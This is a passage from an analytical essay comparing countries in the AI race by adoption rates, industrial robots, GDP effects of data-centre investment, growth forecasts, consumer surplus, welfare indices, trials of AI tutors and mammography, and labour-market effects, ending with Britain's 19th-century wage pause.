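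The US has about 11 times as many users as the UAE, so a politician in either country could claim to be ahead. But India and China each have more than twice as many users as the US, despite their low adoption rates. Counting users favours large countries so strongly that the UAE could never win by this measure, since it would have only 9 million users even if every working-age person there used AI.

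The ranking changed little in the second quarter of 2026. The UAE reached 73.3%, Singapore 64.3% and the US 33.0%, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The US stayed in 21st place, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). South Korea's rate rose quickly, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the early part of that rise to government policy, models that had become much better at Korean, and a craze for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli.

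Microsoft attributes the UAE's lead to an early start. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and used AI in public services. Microsoft also cites a survey in which 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the US.

Income explains much of the rest. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between adoption and GDP per person, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Adoption in the US is lower than its income would predict. In poor countries, the main obstacle is often a lack of internet access. In Zambia, about 12% of working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 34% of those with internet access.

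A country's adoption rate also doesn't show whose AI its people use. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 43% of the Russian market in 2025, so a good part of Russia's adoption was a success for a Chinese firm.

### How Microsoft estimates its rates

Microsoft can't see everybody's use of AI. It starts with data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share it, and counts visits to a list of AI services. It then scales the result up to the whole working-age population:

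AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

Suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users use AI and half its people have a computer. Microsoft would estimate that 20% of the population uses AI on a computer. If people there browse the web as much on phones as on computers, it assumes that the share using AI on a phone is also 20%. It then subtracts 4% (20% of 20%) for people who do both, and estimates that 36% of the population uses AI.

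The subtraction assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they probably are, which would make the estimate too high. If exactly the same people used AI on both devices, the true rate in the example would be 20%, not 36%.

In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data. For these countries, Microsoft blends the national figure with the world average, which gets more weight when fewer people share. This moves estimates for countries with unusually high or low adoption closer to the average. Microsoft also sells AI services, so it benefits when governments worry about a low ranking, though nothing in the method favours one country for that reason.

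### Why the figure for China may be far too low

Misra and colleagues warn that their data is limited in Russia, Iran and partly in China, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning. Misra and colleagues' 2025 list of 19 services includes the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in China.

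The paper also gives two adoption rates for China. The rate is 15.4% in its country table, but in its chart of recent months it more than doubles to 20% after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Using the higher figure, the paper calls China the world's largest AI market, with over 195 million users. Microsoft's later reports continue the lower series. They show China gaining only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest rise of any country in the table, while Chinese models were becoming much more popular.

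The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, found more than 700 million generative AI users in China by the end of June 2026, a penetration rate above 50%, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). That user count is more than four times the 160 million that Microsoft's rate implies.

China ranks about 69th in the world for adoption by Microsoft's figure and third, just ahead of Ireland, by CNNIC's. If CNNIC is right about China and Microsoft is right about everywhere else, the world has about 1.5 billion users instead of 940 million, and average adoption is about 28% instead of 18%.

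The two organisations may be counting different things. CNNIC's 50% is a share of the whole population, including many children and old people, which makes the gap with Microsoft's figure even wider. A person who tried a chatbot once could count as a user in a survey but never appear in computer data. CNNIC also belongs to a government that has set adoption targets and wants to meet them. Microsoft's figure still looks weaker for China, because most Chinese people use AI on phones and through Chinese apps, which Microsoft's Windows data covers poorly. It is one of the least certain numbers in the table, so it is weak evidence that China lags in adoption.

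Ding's argument is about use at work, which neither count measures. CNNIC reports that 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides (People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026)). That share would still be about 230 million people, more than the working-age population of the US. The newspaper also reports that over 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI. A manufacturer counts towards that figure whether it runs its production line with AI or its design office occasionally consults a chatbot.

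### Industrial robots

China's lead is much clearer in factory automation. In 2024 it installed 295,000 industrial robots, 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports from the IFR's latest survey that China installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59%. The US came second with about 38,500, according to Xinhua's Chinese service, so China installed about nine times as many.

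Part of this lead reflects how much China manufactures. But China accounts for around 30% of world manufacturing and is installing robots at about twice the rate that share would suggest. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed there in 2025, so the lead no longer depends mainly on foreign suppliers.

Annual installations show how fast a country is automating. To measure how automated it already is, analysts divide the number of robots in use by the number of factory workers. The Robot Report gives South Korea 1,220 robots for every 10,000 workers, Germany 449, Japan 446 and China 166. The US ranks eighth, ahead of China.

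The Chinese figure of 166 robots per 10,000 workers deserves caution. The IFR had earlier given China 470 for 2023, which put it third in the world, while the new figure puts it outside the top ten. The difference must come mostly from the number of workers, because the number of robots has not fallen. China had about 2 million in use by 2024, around 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A density of 470 implied fewer than 40 million Chinese factory workers, and 166 implies about 120 million.

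Robots are also an imperfect measure of AI. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, as they did long before language models existed. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to direct AI research towards physical uses, and China has many places to try them because it has 2 million robots and the firms to make more. For now, the figures show that China is good at automating factories. This is evidence about its ability to spread AI, but it doesn't measure how much AI is in use.

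### The level of GDP, its growth and a country's share

If AI adoption brings economic benefits, they should eventually appear in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Three different numbers are used to measure economic success, and which countries do best depends on the measure. The figures below are rounded from official statistics and the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025.

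| Measure | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Level of GDP, at market exchange rates | $31 trillion | $19.5 trillion |
| Growth after inflation | About 2% | 5% |
| Share of world output, at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% |
| Share of world output, adjusted for local prices | 15% | Nearly 20% |

The US economy is larger in dollars, but China's is growing faster. China also has the larger share of world output after adjusting for its lower prices. Some economists doubt China's official growth rate. Rhodium Group, for example, put growth in 2025 at no more than 3%.

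A country's share of world output is a relative measure, so it can fall even while the country's economy grows. China's share at market exchange rates has fallen from over 18% in 2021, although its economy has grown about 5% a year according to official figures. Its currency weakened and its prices hardly rose, which made the same output worth less in dollars.

Small changes in growth rates matter if they last. If China kept growing at 5% and the US at 2%, with the same inflation in both and a fixed exchange rate, China's economy would overtake the US economy in about 16 years. If AI raised American growth to 3% and did nothing for China, overtaking would take about 24 years. If AI added the same percentage point to both, the date would hardly change, though people in both countries would be considerably richer by then.

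### What a data centre adds to GDP

AI has so far affected GDP mainly through investment, and this is where claims about its contribution most often go wrong. Economists calculate GDP from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose an American company builds a $100 billion data centre and imports $60 billion of the equipment. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports rise by $60 billion. The GDP formula subtracts imports because GDP covers only what a country produces itself, so the data centre adds $40 billion to American GDP that year, mostly from construction, electrical work and equipment made in the US. The imports don't make America poorer, because subtracting them only removes the foreign-made equipment that was counted in investment.

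The other $60 billion adds to output abroad, much of it in Taiwan, where firms make the chips and assemble the servers. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, largely because of such exports. The actual split is less clear because part of the price of an Nvidia chip pays for design work in California, which national statistics capture imperfectly.

The effect on growth is even easier to overstate, because growth depends on whether investment rises from one year to the next. In the example below, imports always make up 60% of the cost.

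| Year | Spending on data centres | Imports | Added to that year's GDP | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | +$40 billion |
| 2 | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | 0 |
| 3 | $150 billion | $90 billion | $60 billion | +$20 billion |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$60 billion |

In the second year the country builds as much as in the first, so construction adds nothing to growth. In the fourth year construction stops, which lowers GDP by $60 billion even though all the data centres are still running. These figures cover only construction. What people produce with the finished data centres adds to GDP separately and can continue for years.

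### AI's contribution so far

The import adjustment explains why experts have given different answers for the US. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025. Hatzius subtracts imports, while Furman's figure includes them, along with a good deal of ordinary software and equipment.

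Furman's 92% also doesn't mean the economy wouldn't have grown without AI, because some of the money, builders and electricity that went into data centres would have gone into something else.

AI investment would add modestly to US growth in 2026, by a rough calculation. Goldman's economists put that investment at $581 billion, or about 1.8% of GDP. If this is $200 billion more than in 2025 and imports again make up 60%, the increase would add $80 billion to American output, or about a quarter of a percentage point of growth. That is a useful addition in an economy that grows by about 2% a year, but it comes from building AI rather than using it.

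Comparable estimates for China are scarce. The government valued the country's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, an amount equal to almost 1% of GDP. The industry's contribution to GDP was probably smaller, because such totals usually measure sales, which include the cost of everything a firm buys from other firms. China makes more of its own equipment than the US does, so the same spending on data centres should add more to GDP in China, except where the chips are imported.

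The gains from using AI should appear in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that these gains had begun to appear. He estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average rate of the previous decade. His estimate relied partly on a revision that sharply cut official job growth, since the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Productivity figures also fluctuate a lot, and one good year could have causes other than AI.

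For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Software is the most likely place to find a large effect, because programmers adopted AI early. Microsoft reports that developers uploaded code changes to GitHub, a website it owns for storing and sharing code, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, up 78% on a year earlier. Uploads measure activity, though, and an AI agent can upload many small changes where a person would have uploaded one. GDP rises only if the extra activity leads to more or better software.

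Even a large benefit to individual users can look small in the national figures. Suppose that a third of American workers use AI, about the rate Microsoft finds for working-age people, and that it saves each of them 5% of their hours. The country then saves 1.7% of its working hours, and productivity rises by about 1.7% if people use the saved time equally well. This gain happens once, so AI keeps adding to growth only if more people use it every year or it saves them more time.

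### How much growth to expect

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the best-known low forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over or assist within ten years by the savings on each. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that companies would find it profitable in about 23% of those, and that it would cut the cost of the tasks where it was used by about 14%.

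Share of tasks affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

Gain in productivity: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or about 0.7% over ten years

The gain in total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces with the same workers, machines and buildings, is less than 0.07% a year. In the earlier example, such a gain in the US alone would add about four months to the time China takes to overtake it.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are based on AI from 2023 and earlier. If AI could affect half of all tasks, was profitable to use in 80% of those, and cut their cost by 30%, the same formula would give growth of 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year. Agents can now finish a day's programming unaided, which makes these larger inputs more plausible than they were in 2024. Acemoglu also left out any effect of AI on the speed of research, which the highest forecasts depend on.

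*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) examines what could happen if machines did research. In an ordinary economy, new ideas raise output, but more output doesn't quickly produce more researchers, because people take decades to raise and train. If AI can do research, a richer economy can build more AI to produce more ideas, which raise output again.

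Suppose an economy doubles every 24 years, or grows by about 3% a year. Then AI takes over research and production, and each doubling of the economy doubles the research effort, which halves the time until the next doubling. Successive doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 years, so after 45 years the economy is 16 times its original size, and the next doubling takes 18 months. Researchers often call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, which doubles it in under three years.

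The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't rise too fast. If it does, twice the research won't halve the time, and growth may not speed up at all. The second is that AI can do everything essential. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can be limited by whatever is necessary but hard to improve. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but if patients must take it for three years before anyone knows whether it is safe, faster design saves little time.

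In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan count people and organisations among those limits. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as companies, professions and governments can change how they work. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

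Kapoor and Narayanan also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They are cautious because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer, such as a proof, and its performance on open-ended tasks, which make up much of the economy. The two computer scientists had earlier argued for treating AI as a "normal technology", in a paper that Prospect called important but "much less hyped" than predictions of superintelligence. The new essay accepts more of the case for rapid progress but still claims that institutions determine the pace of change.

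The evidence so far best fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. AI has improved enormously since 2023, while most executives have seen no change in productivity and American economic growth remains ordinary. The models of explosive growth could still be right, because they predict a take-off only once AI can do nearly all the necessary work. But anybody who forecasts a take-off soon has to explain how organisations will adapt much faster than they have so far, or how AI will grow the economy without them.

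The forecasts also imply different winners. If the pace of growth depends on institutions, the advantage goes to countries that retrain workers and reorganise firms quickly, as Ding's history suggests. If automated research makes growth explosive, the advantage goes to whoever has the best models, the compute to run them and the factories to build what they design. The US is stronger in models and compute, and China in factories.

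### Who leads on use and growth

The UAE has the highest adoption rate, followed by Singapore. China has the most users if CNNIC's figures are even roughly right, but by Microsoft's rates India has slightly more than China. The US leads neither ranking, although it has far more users than the UAE or Singapore.

China installs far more new industrial robots than any other country, and South Korea has the most robots per factory worker. No equally good comparison exists for AI use inside companies, the form of adoption that matters most in Ding's argument.

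China's economy is growing more than twice as fast as America's, according to official figures, but it was growing even faster before generative AI existed, so the gap isn't evidence that China is winning at AI. The US probably gets more growth from AI investment than China does because its companies spend so much more, though much of that spending goes to foreign suppliers. Taiwan has had the largest measurable gain from the AI boom relative to its size, though it has no leading frontier model and is seldom mentioned in speeches about who is winning.

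## Measuring human welfare

Economic growth matters mainly because it can improve people's lives, so one could judge the AI race by welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. The winner would be the country whose people gain the most from AI. Welfare is an absolute measure, so every country can gain at once. It is harder to measure than output because years of life, knowledge and free time have no common unit, and AI is only one of many things that affect them.

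### Why output and welfare differ

GDP measures what people pay for, so it leaves out what they get free, such as care at home and most chatbot use. It also does not show who receives the income. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out that accidents and natural disasters can raise GDP, because somebody has to pay for the repairs.

Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return, and the next year a free chatbot does the job equally well. If nothing else changes, GDP falls by $300, even though the family is $300 better off. The country as a whole is also $300 better off if the accountant quickly finds another client, but if she doesn't, her loss cancels the family's gain.

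In May 2026 an expert group appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed a set of indicators to be read alongside GDP (UN's *Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026)). There are 31 of them, according to Lokmat Times' *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP*. With separate indicators, users don't have to decide how many dollars a year of life is worth, but they can't name a winner unless one country leads on every indicator. In measures that give a single number, that decision is built into the formula.

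### What AI is worth to its users

Consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay, is the only one of these measures that anyone has calculated for AI itself. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it for the US. They asked about 1,500 American AI users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

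The share of people who refuse the money falls as the offer rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew a curve through those shares, and the area under it gives the average value per user. They then multiplied:

annual consumer surplus = average value per month × number of users × 12

For March 2026: $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion

Stanford HAI reports that the total rose from $112 billion a year earlier, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues start from $116 billion. Both use an average value of $98 a month, but Stanford HAI counts 95 million users in 2025 and the paper counts 99 million, so growth was 54% or 48% respectively. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth since then must have come from at least 7 million new users.

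People value AI unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Half of users would have given it up for a month for $11.40. If every user had valued it at that amount, the total would have been $16 billion, so most of the $172 billion comes from people who value AI far more than the typical user. In figures Collis presented with an earlier estimate, 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1, while 12% would have refused $400.

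The US economy produces about $31 trillion a year, so $172 billion is about 0.55% of GDP. An economics blog post, *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), put the first estimate, $97 billion for 2024, at 0.33% and called it lower than expected. These percentages only give a sense of scale, because GDP measures what people pay for things, while consumer surplus measures the value they get beyond that. The surplus from tap water or electricity would also be very large compared with what people spend on them.

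Several omissions make the estimate too low. The calculation stops at $500, although 12% of people refused even that. The user count covers only ages 18 to 64. People may also have forgotten the AI built into search engines and other products. On the other hand, the question was hypothetical, and people may state a higher price than they would accept for real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also leave out harm to others, loss of expertise, and "digital addiction", which would make a person demand more money for something that did not benefit them.

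Asking people one at a time can also overstate how much a product benefits them as a group. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), found that American students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. They used TikTok partly because everyone else did. Some demand for AI may be similar. A job applicant who needs a chatbot because other applicants have one would ask a high price to give it up, even if all the applicants would be better off without chatbots. Nearly half the users in the AI survey use AI for work, so this effect could matter a good deal, but nobody has yet measured it.

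### How little of the value innovators keep

Users usually receive most of the benefit from a new technology. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the value they created (NBER, *Who Gains from Innovation?*). He found that an innovator at first keeps about 7% of the value as profit above a normal return on capital. Rivals then copy the innovation, and this share shrinks by about a fifth each year, to 2.3% after five years. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) repeated the analysis for separate industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value.

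A firm's profit is therefore a poor guide to how much it benefits others. Two firms could each earn $1 billion, one by inventing something worth $50 billion to its customers and the other by taking business from a rival with an identical product. The 2.2% is an average over half a century, so nobody can use it to calculate one firm's social value from its profit.

Nordhaus's estimate that past innovators kept 2.2% of the value they created offers a check on investors' expectations. He calculated that the rise in internet companies' share prices from 1995 to 2000 would have made sense if the companies could keep 90% of the value they created. In November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. If that were 2.2% of the value the company will create, the total would be $68 trillion, or more than two years of American GDP. Either investors expect benefits on that scale, they expect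 Anthropic to keep a much larger share than past innovators did, or they have paid too much. This calculation is rough, because a company's valuation also includes the normal return, which Nordhaus left out.

AI companies have so far fitted the historical pattern. Collis put users' share of the gains in 2024 at about 93%, by comparing $97 billion of surplus with $7 billion of revenue. The firms' true share was even smaller, since revenue isn't profit and OpenAI was losing money. But this comparison is quickly becoming outdated. By June 2026 the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year worldwide, as much as the whole estimated surplus of American consumers. Most of that revenue came from businesses.

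### The Human Development Index

The best-known ranking of countries by welfare is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

health = (life expectancy − 20) / 65

education = average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (adults' mean years of schooling / 15)

income = (ln income per person − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

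HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

UNDP's *Technical notes* use Nigeria in 2022 to show how the Human Development Index (HDI) is calculated. Life expectancy was 53.6 years, a child could expect 10.5 years of schooling, adults had an average of 7.6 years, and income was $4,755 per person. These figures give scores of 0.517 for health, 0.545 for education and 0.583 for income, which combine into an HDI of 0.548.

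The formula uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Another $1,000 per person would raise Nigeria's HDI by about 0.009 and Iceland's by 0.0007. Income above $75,000 per person doesn't count toward the index. Norway and Switzerland had passed that level in 2023, according to UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), so AI could double Norwegian incomes without changing Norway's score.

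The HDI would miss other effects of AI. Its education score counts years of schooling, not how much pupils learn, so an AI tutor that doubled their progress would not change the score unless they also stayed at school longer.

*Global utvikling i krabbegir* (Zachrisen, 2026) reports that Iceland ranks first, Norway second and South Sudan last in the 2026 edition of the UN Human Development Index. China ranks 74th with a score of 0.813, which puts it in the "very high" group for the first time (Shen, 2026, *China enters very high human development group*). In the 2025 edition, Singapore ranked 13th, the UAE 15th (Gulf News, 2025, *UAE climbs rankings on UN human development index*) and the US 17th.

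### Putting a life's worth into one number

UNDP chose to weight the HDI's three parts equally. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, working paper 2010, journal article 2016) instead derives its weights from economic theory. Jones and Klenow imagine a person who will spend their whole life in some country but doesn't know in advance whether they will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or how soon they will die. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make a life in the US exactly as good as a life in that country.

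In the simplest version of their formula, the answer has four parts:

log of relative welfare = (difference in life expectancy / US life expectancy) × value of a year of life + log of relative consumption + difference in value of leisure − ½ × difference in inequality

Inequality here is the variance of the logarithm of consumption. It lowers welfare because a person who doesn't know what position in society they will have would lose more from being poor than they would gain from being rich.

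The full calculation starts from income per person and adjusts it. The figures below are for the mid-2000s, and the adjustments are in logarithms, so +0.10 means a gain of about 10%.

| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, US = 100 | 67.2 | 10.1 |
| Life expectancy | +0.155 | −0.174 |
| Share of income consumed | −0.152 | −0.311 |
| Leisure | +0.083 | −0.016 |
| Inequality of consumption | +0.102 | +0.048 |
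| Inequality of working hours | +0.124 | −0.014 |
| Welfare, US = 100 | 91.8 | 6.3 |

The French had two thirds of American income but 92% of American welfare. They lived nearly three years longer and worked 535 hours a year per person, counting children and the retired, compared with 877 for Americans. China's welfare was lower than its income suggested because its people died younger and consumed less of what they produced. That result is now out of date because life expectancy in China has roughly caught up with that in the US, at about 79 years, so most of the penalty for shorter lives would disappear.

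Jones and Klenow's measure can be used to judge which benefits of AI would matter most, although they did not apply it to AI themselves. Under their assumptions, one more year of life expectancy is worth about as much to Americans as a permanent 6% rise in consumption. That is about nine times the productivity gain that Acemoglu expected from AI over ten years. A country that used AI to prevent early deaths could therefore gain more than one that used it to raise output, even if the first country's GDP hardly grew. This result depends heavily on the value of a year of life, which Jones and Klenow took from studies of how much Americans pay to avoid risks. Their measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

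### Asking people how satisfied they are

A simpler approach is to ask people how their lives are going. In most countries, the polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people a year to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. A country's score is the average answer. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, which averages three years of these surveys, Finland came first with 7.74. The US was 24th with 6.72, its lowest position until then, and China was 68th with 5.92.

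Surveys that ask people to rate their own lives need no outside judgement about how to weigh health against income, because people do the weighing themselves. But a rating of 7 in Finland may not mean the same as a 7 in China, and people adjust their standards as their lives improve.

Life satisfaction surveys are also too imprecise to detect AI's effect on welfare so far. The British Treasury's guidance values a one-point increase on a ten-point scale, for one person for one year, at about £13,000, or $17,000. The average American user's surplus from AI is $1,494 a year, which would be worth less than a tenth of a point. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.12 points, so it could not reliably detect that effect even if everyone in the country used AI.

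### Separating AI's effect from everything else

The top countries in the Human Development Index (HDI) got there before they had useful AI. UNDP (2025) gives Iceland a score of 0.841 in 1990, 0.967 in 2021 and 0.972 in 2023, so 96% of its rise came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Ranking AI powers by HDI would therefore reward Iceland for its hospitals, schools and fisheries rather than for AI.

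The relevant quantity is the change that AI causes:

effect of AI = welfare with AI − welfare without AI

Nobody can observe what a whole country's HDI would have been without AI. Suppose one country's HDI rises from 0.900 to 0.910 but would have reached 0.908 without AI, while another's rises from 0.700 to 0.715 but would have reached only 0.705. AI has raised the second country's HDI five times as much, though that country still ranks far below the first.

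Comparing welfare across years doesn't isolate AI's effect. The world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, against about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Outside the pandemic years, that was the slowest progress since the index began, and private investment in AI more than doubled that year. It would be wrong to blame AI for the slowdown, just as it would be wrong to credit AI with Iceland's success. Comparing heavy and light users of AI doesn't help much either, because rich countries have both more AI users and longer lives.

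Nobody appears to have ranked countries by AI's effect on welfare. The consumer surplus estimates cover only the US, so they can't show whether Americans gain more than people elsewhere. But such a ranking is feasible. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis et al., 2023) valued ten digital products, such as search engines and social media, in 13 countries and found that poorer countries gained more relative to their incomes.

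Either the US or China could have the larger total surplus. With the 700 million users in its official count, China would match the American total of $172 billion if its average user valued AI at $20.50 a month, about a sixth of the American average. Income per person in China is also about a sixth of the American level, or slightly less.

### What trials show in hospitals and schools

Randomised trials come closest to measuring the effect of AI, because chance decides who gets it and the other group shows what would have happened without it. In one of the largest, about 106,000 women in Sweden had breast cancer screening either with AI support or in the usual way, with two radiologists reading each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) gives the full results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers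 with no more false alarms than standard screening, which caught 73.8%. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

In other words, for every 100 women with cancer, screening with AI found about seven more than screening without it. This doesn't mean that seven lives were saved, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm and others might have been just as treatable a year later. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The saving in radiologists' time is more certain, but its value depends on how hospitals use it.

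The Swedish hospitals used specialised software from a small Dutch company, and neither country has a model that matches the best American ones. For benefits of this kind, a health service that can run a good trial and act on the result matters more than a lead in AI research.

Evidence this good is rare in medicine. Lynch cites a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. She also reports that doctors with AI note-taking tools spent up to 83% less time writing notes and had less burnout.

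Three trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. Their effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' results are spread. The last column shows where each effect would move a pupil who would otherwise have ranked in the middle of 100.

| Trial | Effect | A middling pupil's new position, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone, led by teachers for eight weeks | +0.26 in maths | 60th |
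| Khan Academy with an AI tutor, 18 schools in Tennessee | Small gains, much like those without the tutor | Little changed |
| AI tutors in courses by 30 instructors at an American university | −0.37 in final grades | 36th |

The first result comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), which puts the gain at more than a year of typical progress. Google was testing its own product. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gaps within classes. In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low found that the Tennessee pupils seldom used the tutor, which would explain why it had so little effect. Liu and colleagues reported the fall in university grades in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026).

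A plausible explanation is that the Sierra Leonean teachers decided when and how pupils used the AI, while the university students could let it do their thinking. The trials can't prove this because they also differed in many other ways, including the pupils' ages, the subjects and the quality of the ordinary teaching. But they do show that the same amount of AI use doesn't always produce the same amount of learning, so a country where every student has an AI tutor could be getting either the first result or the third.

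### Young and white-collar workers

No trial can show what AI does to a whole labour market, so economists compare workers who are more and less exposed to it. The clearest warning sign is that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown, as Lynch reports. Customer service and other exposed occupations show a similar pattern. A general slump in software would probably have hurt older developers too, so the difference in age points towards AI, which is good at the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners. However, firms that are short of money or unsure about the future tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young workers first whether or not AI is the cause.

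In a wider estimate, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

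The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the timing suggests that AI doesn't explain the whole fall. The fall began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done more than experiment with AI. Interest rates had just risen steeply, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree. AI is a better explanation for the past year or two, since agents can now do whole tasks. But in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, more than 80% of firms still reported no effect on employment.

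By even a rough calculation, these jobs matter to any welfare total. If each of the 1.5 million would have paid $80,000, the missing pay is $120 billion a year, or about 70% of the estimated consumer surplus from AI. If AI caused a quarter of the gap, its share would be $30 billion. The true loss would be smaller, because many of the people affected found other work and some of the money went to shareholders or customers. The loss could also last for years, because people who start their careers in a bad market tend to earn less long afterwards.

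Better data would narrow the range. The American think tank EIG (2026) lists several recent calls for it, including a letter from economists urging the Department of Labor to improve its measurement of AI's effect on jobs.

### How Britain led while its workers waited

Britain in the early 19th century had the kind of lead that governments now want in AI. It had the best steam engines and textile machines, and by the middle of the century it made about half the world's iron and cotton cloth. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen asked what British workers gained from this lead.

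| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In the first period, wages grew by only 0.2% a year, and Allen finds that they hardly grew after 1800. The rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840. Allen named the pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 60 in 1845.

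Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable, so its owners took most of the gains and reinvested much of the money in more factories and railways. In his account, once this investment had built up enough capital for the whole workforce, employers had to compete for workers, and wages grew as fast as productivity, and later faster.

Other historians dispute the size of the pause. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein then rebuilt the price data and found a rise of less than 15% from the 1780s to the 1850s. In 2005 Gregory Clark used different prices and rents and found much faster growth than Feinstein had. They disagree mainly because estimating real wages requires knowing what workers bought and what it cost, and records of rents and family budgets are sparse.

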